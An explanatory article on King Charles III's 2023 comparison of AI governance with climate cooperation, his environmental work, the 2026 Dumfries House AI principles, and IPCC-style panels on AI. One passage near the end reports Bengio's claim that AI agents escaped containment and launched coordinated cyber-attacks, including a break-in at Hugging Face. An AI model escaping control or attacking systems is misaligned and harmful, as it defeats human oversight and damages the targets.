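# King Charles III's comparison of AI risks with climate change

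## What did the King say about AI and climate change at Bletchley?

On 1 November 2023, King Charles III told the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in a recorded video message, that the world should address the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) as the international community has sought to tackle climate change. The summit was the first global meeting of governments on the dangers of advanced AI. Charles had campaigned on the environment for decades before he became king. He made the comparison in two sentences and did not specify which parts of climate policy he had in mind, so any interpretation has to start from the wording and the occasion.

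### The summit

The British government, then led by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, hosted the two-day meeting on the estate north of London where Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, welcomed delegates to the "first ever global summit on Frontier AI safety" (*Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which in 2023 were models like those behind ChatGPT, and their successors.

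Satariano and Specia report in *Global leaders warn AI could cause ‘catastrophic’ harm* that 28 countries attended the summit. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Tencent sent executives, and Elon Musk was in the audience when the King's video played. Some civil society groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, also attended.

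The 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which the British government released that morning. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to identify shared risks, to build their own policies around them, and to cooperate, because many of the risks cross borders. Satariano and Specia noted that the signatories set no specific policy goals, though South Korea and France were due to hold further summits within a year. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed the declaration as an important step and highlighted the "particularly strong responsibility" it placed on developers of frontier AI.

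### The address

Charles recorded his message at Buckingham Palace before leaving for a state visit to Kenya. Elston (2023) quoted most of it in *King warns of urgent need to ‘combat significant risks of powerful AI’*, written for the Press Association, the British news agency. The King called AI "one of the greatest technological leaps in the history of human endeavour". He said many of "the greatest thinkers of our age" rank its rise with splitting the atom, discovering electricity, inventing the world wide web and even learning to control fire.

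He also described AI's possible benefits. It might help doctors treat, and perhaps cure, cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's. It might "hasten our journey towards net zero", the point at which people remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they add, and bring "potentially limitless clean, green energy". It might also make everyday life a bit easier. He said all of this depended on countries working together against the risks.

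The King was fairly restrained about the risks. He spoke of models "that some predict could surpass human abilities, even human understanding", and of the difficulty of preparing for unintended consequences. The duties he listed were more familiar: to protect people's privacy and livelihoods, to secure democracies from harm, and to see that everyone shares in the benefits. He assigned them to "those with responsibility" without saying who they were. In the passages that reporters quoted, he did not use the Declaration's word "catastrophic" or speak of human extinction, as Musk did.

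The King said he was "proud" that the summit was taking place in the birthplace of modern computing. He also gave a reason for acting internationally: "AI does not respect international boundaries," as quoted in Fox News' *King Charles III addresses Bletchley Park AI summit* (2023). If one country's AI can do harm in another, no country can protect itself alone, so the obvious next step is to look for a similar problem on which countries already cooperate.

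The King's example was climate change. "That is how the international community has sought to tackle climate change," he said in remarks carried by the news service Nordot, "to light a path to net zero" and to safeguard the planet's future. He added that "we must similarly address the risks presented by AI" and do so "with a sense of urgency, unity and collective strength".

### What the comparison covers

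Nordot's quotation begins with "That is how" and omits what "that" refers to, but two small outlets paraphrased the preceding passage. According to Global Village Space's *King Charles Calls for Urgency and Unity in Addressing AI Risks*, the King stressed the importance of conversations across societies, governments, civil society and the private sector. Weekly Voice's *King Charles III Delivers Message at UK AI Summit* says he called for dialogue across all levels of society, business and government. The two articles make the same points in nearly the same order, including Musk's failure to explain how AI might end humanity, so they probably rework a single earlier report and should be counted as one source. The paraphrase fits the quotation grammatically, because "That is how" must refer to a method, and a conversation across the whole of society is a method.

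On this reading, the King wanted governments to deal with AI as they have sought to deal with climate change, by talking to one another and to companies, campaigners and the public. The summit partly did this. The British government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the chairs of the first day's roundtables, lists governments, leading AI companies, civil society and academia as participants. But trade unions and civil society organisations called the event a missed opportunity, partly because workers had no place at it and big technology companies dominated it, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Safety Summit*. Several people at Bletchley also thought the conversation was not yet broad enough. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, wanted unions and "ordinary people" at future meetings, and Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser,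 said after the roundtable she chaired that this "needs to be everybody's conversation".

The King compared how AI and climate change should be addressed, since "similarly" modifies the verb "address". He did not claim that they are equally dangerous, or dangerous in the same way. His claims about magnitude came elsewhere in the speech, where he compared AI with inventions such as electricity and fire. The nearest he came to ranking the two dangers was the word "urgency", which implies little more than that both are pressing.

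The first sentence carefully says only that countries have "sought to tackle" climate change. This credits them with an effort, so even someone who believes the effort has gone badly can agree. The wording let the King avoid an obvious objection about emissions, but it also weakened his recommendation, since he held up a method without claiming that it had worked.

The King also did not point to any institution or ask for a regulator. He mentioned neither the UNFCCC, the 1992 United Nations treaty under which countries negotiate on climate, nor the IPCC, the panel that assesses climate science for governments, although six days earlier Sunak had proposed an expert panel for AI modelled on the IPCC. Others at the summit were more specific. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, offered clinical trials and the international regulation of the nuclear industry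 as precedents, according to Computer Weekly. Both involve outside bodies that enforce rules. Van Huffelen said that she did not want voluntary commitments "to be the endgame". A listener could fully accept the King's climate comparison and either agree with her or prefer voluntary commitments.

AI and climate change are connected in two other ways that are easy to confuse with the King's comparison. The first is the hope that AI will help to cut emissions. The King expressed this hope himself, and because he used the phrase "net zero" both there and in the comparison, a quick reader can mistake the two passages for one. Net zero is something AI may help to achieve in the first passage, while in the comparison it is the goal of a cooperative effort that he wanted governments to copy. The second connection is AI's own use of electricity. The data centres that train and run AI models use a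 great deal of power, and they add to emissions where that power comes from fossil fuels. The quoted passages don't mention this, and the King's argument would be unaffected if the AI industry ran entirely on clean power.

### What a king may say

Charles spoke as a constitutional monarch, which limits how much personal opinion anyone can read into his words. By convention, the British monarch takes no side in party politics and acts on the advice of ministers. No statute lists the subjects he may discuss, but in practice he can thank, encourage and express concern, especially where the main parties agree, and he avoids telling governments which policy to choose.

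Ministers' role in the King's speeches varies with the occasion. They write the entire speech he reads to open Parliament, and Charles gave his first as King on 7 November 2023, six days after Bletchley. The Christmas broadcast is by tradition the monarch's own. A message to foreign governments at a summit hosted by his own government falls somewhere between the two, and officials very likely saw the text in advance.

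The climate comparison stayed within these limits. Net zero by 2050 was already British law, and the purpose of the summit was international cooperation on AI. A call for a treaty or a regulator would have exceeded the limits, because ministers had not adopted either as policy. The vagueness of the comparison may therefore reflect the King's office as much as his thinking, and it does not show that he had no view on how AI should be governed.

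Elston, Fox News and the other outlets that covered the address did not say who drafted it, and the wording offers conflicting hints. In his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), on 26 October, Sunak had said that "AI does not respect borders", which is nearly the same as the King's line about boundaries. The same officials may have worked on both texts, or the phrase may only have been common at the time. But Charles had already raised AI and climate change together on 18 October, in The Royal Family's *The King's speech at Mansion House*. He also seems to have regarded at least one of his speeches from that year as his own message. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, recalled in the BBC's *King handed Nvidia boss a letter warning of AI dangers* that the King had personally given him a copy of a 2023 speech containing a warning about AI. That speech may well have been the Bletchley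 address.

The King was similarly cautious in September 2026, when he invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* reported that a royal official had said beforehand that the King would not offer his own views. Scripps News' *The king and AI* (2026) still credited him with "a stark warning".

### How the press reported it

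Most reporters in 2023 gave the comparison little attention. Elston quoted the address at length but left the comparison to the last line of her report. There she mentioned the international community's cooperation on climate change in her own words, then quoted the sentence beginning "We must similarly". The Gibraltar Chronicle was among the papers that ran her report, so many readers will have seen the comparison only in that form, if at all.

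Fox News quoted "urgency, unity and collective strength" in its opening sentence but left out the sentence about climate change that "similarly" refers to. It kept the passage on AI and net zero, so its readers learned that the King thought AI might help with climate change, but not that he thought governments should learn from climate change in handling AI. The Australian Women's Weekly also reported the hope that AI would transform the fight against climate change, and the call for urgency and unity. Reporters most often quoted the "clear imperative" to keep AI "safe and secure", which appeared in Fox News, Satariano and Specia, and Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit*. Satariano and Specia did not mention the comparison, and Computer Weekly's long review of the first day did not mention the King.

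The outlets that reported the comparison tended to blur it. CryptoSlate's *King Charles decrees 'rapidly advancing AI' needs to be 'safe and secure'* summarised it accurately in a clause, but put the words "rapidly advancing" in quotation marks where Elston has the King saying "rapidly evolving". Weekly Voice changed his closing phrase to "rapid, united, and cooperative efforts", also in quotation marks. Nordot, which had the best text of the comparison, introduced it as a warning to tackle AI "before it is too late", though the King sets no deadline in the words it quoted. Global Village Space gave the comparison the most prominence, describing it in the line under its headline as a parallel between the challenges of advanced AI and the urgency of addressing climate change. This wording shifts the King's point slightly, from how countries should cooperate towards how serious the two problems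 are.

None of these writers asked whether climate cooperation was a good model for AI. Experts that day commented mostly on the Declaration, as Ó hÉigeartaigh did, and on the companies' safety promises. Almost no one analysed the King's remark, and the serious arguments for and against treating AI like climate change come from people who were not writing about him.

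## How does the comparison fit the King's environmental work?

By the time of the Bletchley summit, Charles had campaigned on the environment for more than fifty years, and for much of that time he had complained that the world was acting too slowly. That makes climate change a slightly odd model for him to choose, but the choice makes more sense given his method of bringing business leaders together and asking them to support voluntary aims. He used that method first on climate change and then, in 2026, on AI.

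### What he asked for, and of whom

Charles gave his first major speech on the environment in Cardiff in February 1970, aged 21, at a conference on the Welsh countryside. He spoke about pollution from oil at sea, chemicals in rivers, fumes from cars and aircraft, and packaging that never rots. He addressed the public as much as industry and asked whether people would accept higher prices and more rules in return for a cleaner country.

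In a speech in Rio de Janeiro in March 2009, Charles said the world had less than 100 months to change its behaviour before it risked catastrophic climate change. He was then trying to persuade rich countries to pay to keep tropical forests standing. The 100 months ran out in July 2017, and commentators sceptical of climate policy listed the warning among failed predictions. This is a bit unfair, since his deadline was for losing the chance to avoid the danger, and the absence of a catastrophe in 2017 doesn't refute that. But this also makes the claim very hard to test. Some researchers who fully accept climate science also dislike deadlines, because people who watch one pass may stop listening or give up.

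Charles kept setting deadlines. In *The State of the Global Environment*, a November 2019 address at Lincoln University in New Zealand, he said the world could still change course "but really only in the next ten years". Two years later he told world leaders that time had run out.

In *Harmony* (2010), a book for general readers written with Tony Juniper and Ian Skelly, Charles argued that modern people had come to see nature as a machine to exploit, and that this mistake had led to the environmental crisis. He called for a change of outlook and wanted farmers, architects and economists to work with natural patterns and limits, as he thought many older traditions had done. He returned to this idea in his remarks on AI sixteen years later.

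His most detailed requests to governments came at COP26, the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow. In *A speech by HRH The Prince of Wales at the Opening Ceremony* (2021), he called climate change and the loss of species "an even greater existential threat" than Covid-19. He asked leaders to put a value on carbon, so that capturing it would pay, and to agree clear market signals worldwide, so that investors could count on the rules not changing. He expected most of the money to come from business because, he said, only the private sector had enough to offer a real prospect of changing the economy. He wanted a "vast military-style campaign" to put that money to use.

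At Bletchley, the King credited the "international community" with the climate effort. But he had spent the years before courting chief executives, and the role of governments in that work was to set the terms.

### A model he found wanting

Two weeks before Bletchley, Charles spoke at a dinner at Mansion House in the City of London and described AI and climate change as signs of a "watershed age". According to the Royal Family's text of the speech, he asked whether AI would bring plenty and leisure, or take people's jobs and then surpass their minds. On climate change, he took the facts as settled and asked instead about willpower, and whether scenes of communities "scarred by fire and flood" were enough to make people act and accept sacrifices.

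He then said he believed society was up to such challenges, and he named an instinct to cooperate among its strengths. But he was still asking whether burning towns would move anyone, which implies that he did not think the response had been adequate. He was blunter on 1 December 2023, a month after Bletchley, when he opened the leaders' summit at COP28 in Dubai. He said that there had been some important progress but that the world remained "dreadfully far off track". He also asked how countries could strengthen international organisations that they had founded in a different era.

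Charles therefore recommended to AI ministers an effort that he judged to be failing to meet its own goals. He may have admired the method and blamed its slow results on a lack of will, which fits both the Mansion House question and his call for "urgency" at Bletchley. He may have meant that governments should cooperate on AI sooner than they did on the climate, though he did not say so in the passages that reporters quoted. Or he may have picked a flattering example because he was greeting foreign delegations as a host. The first explanation fits his record best. In his climate speeches, he repeatedly complains about delay but almost never suggests that countries should have tried something other than working together.

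### Charters for companies

Charles has contributed to climate policy mostly by bringing together influential people whom he has no authority to command. In the New Zealand address, he said he had spent nearly forty years encouraging companies to behave responsibly. He had just set up a Sustainable Markets Council, with the support of the World Economic Forum, to recruit leaders from industry and finance. The council grew into the Sustainable Markets Initiative.

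He used aviation to explain the reasoning. Fewer than five per cent of airports handle ninety per cent of international flights, so supplying cleaner fuel at a small number of airports could noticeably change the whole industry's emissions. If a few organisations control most of a problem, someone who can bring them together may achieve a lot without passing a law. The approach is less promising for farming, which he also wanted to change, because millions of producers would have to take part.

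In January 2021 the Initiative published the Terra Carta, or "Earth Charter", whose name deliberately echoes Magna Carta. It contains nearly a hundred proposed actions. Companies that sign up promise to support the goal of net zero by 2050 or earlier, and to give nature more weight in their decisions. Signing is voluntary, and no public authority monitors the signatories or can punish them. The Initiative also awards a Terra Carta Seal to companies with a credible plan for reaching net zero. The award gives firms some reason to prepare a plan, but doing so is much easier than cutting emissions.

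The charter's results are hard to judge. In Glasgow, Charles described it by the number of its actions, the ten heavily polluting industries it covered and the "trillions of dollars" he hoped to steer towards them, which are measures of activity rather than results. Many large companies were setting climate targets anyway, under pressure from investors and regulators, so a fall in a signatory's emissions would not show that the charter had caused it.

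He continued this work after becoming king in 2022. *The King marks London Climate Action Week* (2023) describes a private meeting in June 2023 at which he heard discussions of how to finance promising technologies and spread them quickly. The Initiative also produced an Astra Carta, on the sustainable use of space. By the time he turned to AI, he had a fairly standard procedure.

### From Bletchley to Dumfries House

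Charles approached the AI industry personally. In September 2025 he hosted Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at a Windsor banquet. That November he presented awards to several AI figures, including Huang, and handed Huang the speech that Huang later described to the BBC. The Next Web identifies it as the King's address to the AI Safety Summit, which included the climate comparison. In April 2026 he met Huang again in Washington, along with executives from Apple, Amazon and Google.

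The larger meeting took place on 17 September 2026 at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation. It was organised by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs private discussions on international affairs. Ditchley had also helped prepare for Bletchley by holding a discussion with leading AI researchers and Chinese participants. The Next Web put the planned guest list at about 30. Attendees included Huang, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

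A royal official had promised that the King would only "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate". His opening remarks stretched that promise. According to an Associated Press report on ABC News, he called the development of AI "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure" and warned of "existential dangers" if the technology fell into the wrong hands. He asked whether the world needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". O'Sullivan (2026) took the headline *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence* from this passage. The King endorsed no policy and phrased the point about control as a question, but calling something deeply concerning is an opinion, and his language was far less restrained than at Bletchley. He was now speaking about AI much as he had spoken about the climate in Glasgow, describing an existential threat and very little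 time to address it.

He also asked the guests how to "build international cooperation and consensus", which is the main idea behind his climate comparison, though he did not mention climate in the question. Huang, who spoke afterwards, said each company should develop its own technology safely and hold back any product that was not safe enough. He had criticised a recent proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown. Huang and Amodei disagree about an assumption behind the King's comparison, that no one can deal with the problem alone.

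### The ten principles

Ditchley continued the talks in private through the autumn and published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December 2026, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten. In slightly shortened form, they are:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
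3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and should not go unaccountable.
5. Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are ultimate.
6. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling and dignified work.
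10. AI can and should improve education for the young and the disadvantaged.

Few people would object to any of these principles, but each comes with more specific points that the drafters call practical implications. Thesis9, drawing on Politico, gives some examples. Where AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security, people should be able to appeal to a human being. Children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation. Data centres may be unsustainable, politically as well as environmentally, if companies build them without involving local communities.

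ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported the fifth principle as a demand that humans always control the technology, but the principle's heading is about accountability, which is a weaker requirement. A company can answer for a system's actions afterward without having been able to stop them, and many of the people who attended worry about losing control.

Accounts also differ on what the companies agreed to. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, followed the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories". Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, wrote that the document has no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) supports Faisal. It mentions "participants"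 from those companies and Amazon, who contributed to the text along with people from government, universities, charities and philanthropy. Contributing to a document is a smaller commitment than signing it, and a company could later say that its employee had only attended the discussions.

The firms that Ditchley names include no Chinese company, although the list is incomplete. The Chinese government and Tencent had both sent people to Bletchley. The absence of Chinese companies would be a serious gap if the aim is to address AI as countries have sought to address climate change, because the AI companies at Dumfries House see Chinese developers as their main foreign rivals.

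Ditchley states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Nobody is responsible for checking whether companies follow the principles, and there are no deadlines or penalties for ignoring them. By contrast, LaCasse reports that the voluntary commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in September 2026 give them until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation, though nobody knows what happens to a company that misses the date.

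### Praise and criticism

Supporters mostly praised the principles for something other than enforcement. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, called them "timely". In The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Hassabis said he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values and people's relationship with technology. As the head of an AI laboratory, he has an obvious interest in looking beyond regulation, but he does not seem to think that values are enough. He also said that the time available to get the science right was shrinking and that safety research needed at least ten times the resources, and he had separately called for a global standards organisation for AI, based in the United States.

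John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers would still have to establish who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, test and monitor systems as they change, and be able to step in when something goes wrong.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the most prominent critic, though he too welcomed the text. He told the BBC that recent cyber-attacks, and warnings that AI could soon break the encryption protecting online data, showed that companies could not go on acting as if the decisions were theirs alone. He also complained that governments had been courting AI firms with incentives while the firms warned about their own products. This is a sound objection to relying on the principles, and the King could agree with it, since he said that they could never be the final word.

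The privacy of the process is a separate problem. The Next Web pointed out before the September meeting that outsiders cannot tell convening from lobbying without knowing what people said. Ditchley's defence is that people speak more candidly without an audience, and the King said on 4 December that the talks had included "robust debate" and some disagreement. The public still does not know which proposals the companies resisted. At a UN climate conference, for all its faults, governments put their names to positions and campaigners can watch at least some of the negotiation.

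A published text can still be useful without enforcement. Thesis9 notes that if a company that helped write the principles later removes people's right to appeal to a human, campaigners and journalists can quote its own standard against it. The Terra Carta works in the same way and has the same weakness, because embarrassment only influences companies that care more about their reputation than about what they would give up.

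Charles has not carried over the part of his climate work that was aimed at governments. In the Glasgow speech he asked them to put a value on carbon and agree on global market signals, because chief executives had told him that voluntary effort would not be enough without such measures. The Dumfries House Principles contain no comparable measures, such as a licence for the most capable models or liability for the harm they do. This is partly because he had more freedom to recommend policies as Prince of Wales than he has as King. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who attended the reception, is seeking an international agreement on AI through Britain's presidency of the G20. Any binding rules would have to come from government efforts like this one.

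### From the climate to harmony

In the passages that ABC News, The Straits Times and LaCasse quoted from his 2026 speeches on AI, the King speaks of harmony, as he did in his 2010 book, and does not repeat the climate comparison. At Dumfries House he said harmony was relevant to AI because people must consider innovation "within the wider systems upon which we all depend". In December he said that technological progress and human values could develop "in harmony with one another", and that he wanted humanity, "as part of nature", to remain sacred.

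The climate comparison concerned how countries should cooperate, while harmony concerns what technology is for. Harmony is an even vaguer guide to governing AI than the sentence at Bletchley, since it leaves open who should negotiate, over what, and how to judge success. However, it brings the environment directly into AI policy. In 2023 the climate was only an example for AI governance to follow, whereas the 2026 principles include environmental damage among the things AI developers should avoid. In the King's Foundation's announcement, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, D'Cruz (2026) calls the approach "environmentally conscious" and, in language that sounds more like Charles's than Nvidia's, commends "the wisdom of the natural world".

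The King still supports international cooperation on climate change. On 11 November 2026 he sent a message to leaders at COP31 in Antalya, stressing this cooperation and concrete steps, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere Kralı 3. Charles, COP31 için Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'a teşekkür etti*. Greater Belize Media's *King Charles* (2026) reported that he urged them to turn their commitments into practical action. He also warned that later generations would judge deeds and not promises, according to the German site Viply's summary in *Eindringliche Worte von König Charles III. zur Weltklimakonferenz* (2026).

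Three weeks later he presented ten promises about AI. He seems to have been aware of the difficulty, because he told the reception he hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation" of the principles, with "little time to lose".

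## What has AI governance borrowed from climate institutions?

The King offered climate cooperation as an example for AI in November 2023. Several politicians and AI executives had done much the same in the previous fortnight, mostly with the IPCC in mind. Governments have since created two scientific panels on AI that borrow from the IPCC, but nothing like the climate treaty.

*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, published on 19 October 2023, argued that politicians did not yet know what they were regulating, or why. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote the article with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They wanted a body of experts to tell governments which AI models existed, what they could do and where they might be in three years. The body would stay out of policy, which they thought would keep it impartial.

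Eight days later, they and five others, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, published a fuller plan, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). The panel would have no regulatory authority and would cover only safety and security. It would protect companies' trade secrets so that they would be willing to share details, and it would help develop standard tests of what AI systems can do.

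Demis Hassabis used climate change as a warning as well as a model. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* summarises his Guardian interview that October. He said that countries had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change, that people were now living with the consequences, and that the world could not risk a similar delay with AI. He wanted to start with something like the IPCC, and also hoped for equivalents of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

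Rishi Sunak made the idea government policy, and the King's comparison fitted that policy well. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, on 26 October, Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He proposed that the countries and organisations coming to Bletchley nominate a global panel to report on the state of AI science. On 2 November, the day after the King's message, he announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that they had agreed. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would chair the first report.

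### How the IPCC works

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes how an assessment proceeds. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts to draft an outline, and the member governments then agree on the scope, timetable and budget. After another round of nominations, the IPCC's Bureau, a committee made up mostly of scientists, chooses the authors, who are volunteers.

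IPCC authors review published research and write a first draft, which other experts comment on. Governments join the experts in commenting on the second draft. The authors have to consider every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies. The authors also use a fixed vocabulary to state how confident they are in each key finding.

Government delegates then meet to go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on the wording. The authors attend to make sure each change is consistent with the science. Delegates don't negotiate the underlying chapters this way, but according to the IPCC (2024), authors may afterwards edit a chapter to match the approved summary, so the negotiation can affect the chapters too.

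This odd way of writing about science has a purpose. The summary is the part that ministers and journalists read, and *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, calls the meeting "the last chance to shape" the assessment. A government that has agreed to every sentence will find it awkward to dispute the findings later. Bill Hare of the research group Climate Analytics gives an example in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC's timetable. When countries first reviewed their collective progress under the Paris Agreement, IPCC authors were able to challenge governments' arguments and establish that national pledges fell well short.

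Each IPCC assessment cycle produces three main reports, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to cut emissions, followed by a synthesis. The last three cycles took about 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 years, according to Carbon Brief's dates. The pandemic slowed the most recent one.

The IPCC can't make rules, recommend a particular policy or force a government to act on its findings. Its publication dates also depend on governments, which failed at six meetings in a row to agree whether all three of the next reports should appear before the Paris review of 2028. India, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want later dates, saying that poorer countries need more time to take part. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the concerns about inclusion were legitimate.

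On 4 December 2026, the day the Dumfries House Principles appeared, the IPCC's members finally agreed a budget for 2027 but again postponed talks on the timetable for the seventh assessment report, this time until March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's work on physical science, calling its upbeat press release "misleading". The United States may not be at the March talks, because the White House announced in January 2026 that it intended to leave both the IPCC and the UNFCCC, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal explains.

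### Two scientific panels for AI

Bengio's group published an interim report in May 2024 and the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025. The group soon found a yearly report too slow, and in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced shorter "Key Updates" to appear between editions. The first came out on 15 October 2025 and the second, on safeguards and risk management, on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026.

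More than 100 experts contributed to that edition. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The secretariat is part of the British government's AI Security Institute, so the report depends more on one country's support than the IPCC does.

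The UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not cover military uses of AI. The Assembly asked for a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, which is almost exactly the IPCC's rule. The United States voted against the members' appointment. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

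The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, including security, economics, human rights and child safety. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next report is due in time for a second meeting, in New York in May 2027.

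| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Five and a half to seven and a half years for recent cycles | About a year, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on urgent topics |
| Government control | Governments approve the summary line by line | Governments nominate advisers; experts decide the content | The General Assembly appoints the members; they write the report |
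| Company data | Relies mainly on published research | No power to demand it | No power to demand it |

Both AI panels are much faster than the IPCC, partly because they skip line-by-line approval by governments. Without that approval, a minister who dislikes a conclusion can more easily ignore it. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a panel led by researchers "rather than political appointees or diplomats", so they were proposing to copy the IPCC's synthesis of evidence without the approval process that commits governments to its findings.

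Even a yearly report may come too late. In September 2026, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents had recently escaped their containment and launched coordinated cyber-attacks. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, too late for either panel's latest report to cover it.

The IPCC offers little help with the harder problem of access to evidence. Climate scientists can measure temperatures and carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission, but much of the evidence about frontier AI, such as internal tests and the behaviour of unreleased models, belongs to the companies that build it. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists companies' control over key information among the problems that Bengio's group identified. Suleyman and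 Schmidt hoped that companies would report voluntarily to a body they trusted. This may work for ordinary technical details, but companies have the most reason to withhold results that would worry a regulator.

### Is the IPCC the right model?

Some scholars doubted from the start that the IPCC model would transfer well to AI. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including Bengio, saw value in an international panel on frontier AI but warned that it would face serious difficulties because future capabilities are hard to predict, the technology changes quickly, and politics could distort the panel's work. The IPCC also faced the risk of political distortion, but it could draw on decades of research into how greenhouse gases warm the planet.

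Pouget, Dennis and colleagues went further in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They argued that no single body could do everything people wanted from an "IPCC for AI", because wide political participation conflicts with speed and scientific independence. They recommended a broad assessment under the UN and a narrower one, led by independent scientists, on the risks of advanced AI. This is roughly the arrangement that now exists. It seems better than one panel trying to satisfy 195 governments, although with two reports a government can more easily quote whichever suits it.

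Another objection is that studying AI can become a reason not to regulate it. After Bletchley, Mercedes Bunz of King's College London questioned Sunak's argument that governments should understand AI before regulating it, because the British government was already using AI in welfare, housing and migration. Her colleague Peta Masters suspected leading developers of mystifying outsiders to stay "in the driver's seat". Both comments appear in the college's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). Neither was about the panel, but AI companies can easily support an advisory body that has no powers.

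Supporters of the model reply that scientific assessment can lead to rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, had co-written the plan with Suleyman and Amodei. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), he saw Bengio's group as a possible first step towards a permanent scientific organisation. The climate record gives him some support, since governments created the UNFCCC four years after the IPCC, and the panel's fifth assessment helped to shape the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement. But governments had to choose to negotiate a climate treaty, and so far they have not chosen to negotiate one on AI, although they have had scientific reports on it since 2024.

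### Summits without a treaty

The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley is the closest equivalent to the yearly COPs. A COP is a meeting of countries that have joined a treaty and must report on emissions, with a permanent secretariat and an agenda that carries over from year to year. The AI summits are not based on a treaty. Each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and no country is obliged to attend.

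The hosts have used that freedom to move away from safety. At Bletchley, according to the UK government's record, participants put off "more ambitious policies" until the meetings in South Korea and France. Safety was still central in Seoul in May 2024, but it shared the agenda with innovation and inclusion. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid them.

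The event became the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025, and the French government emphasised investment and public benefit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the final statement, though for different reasons. British officials thought it didn't address national security enough and lacked practical detail on global governance.

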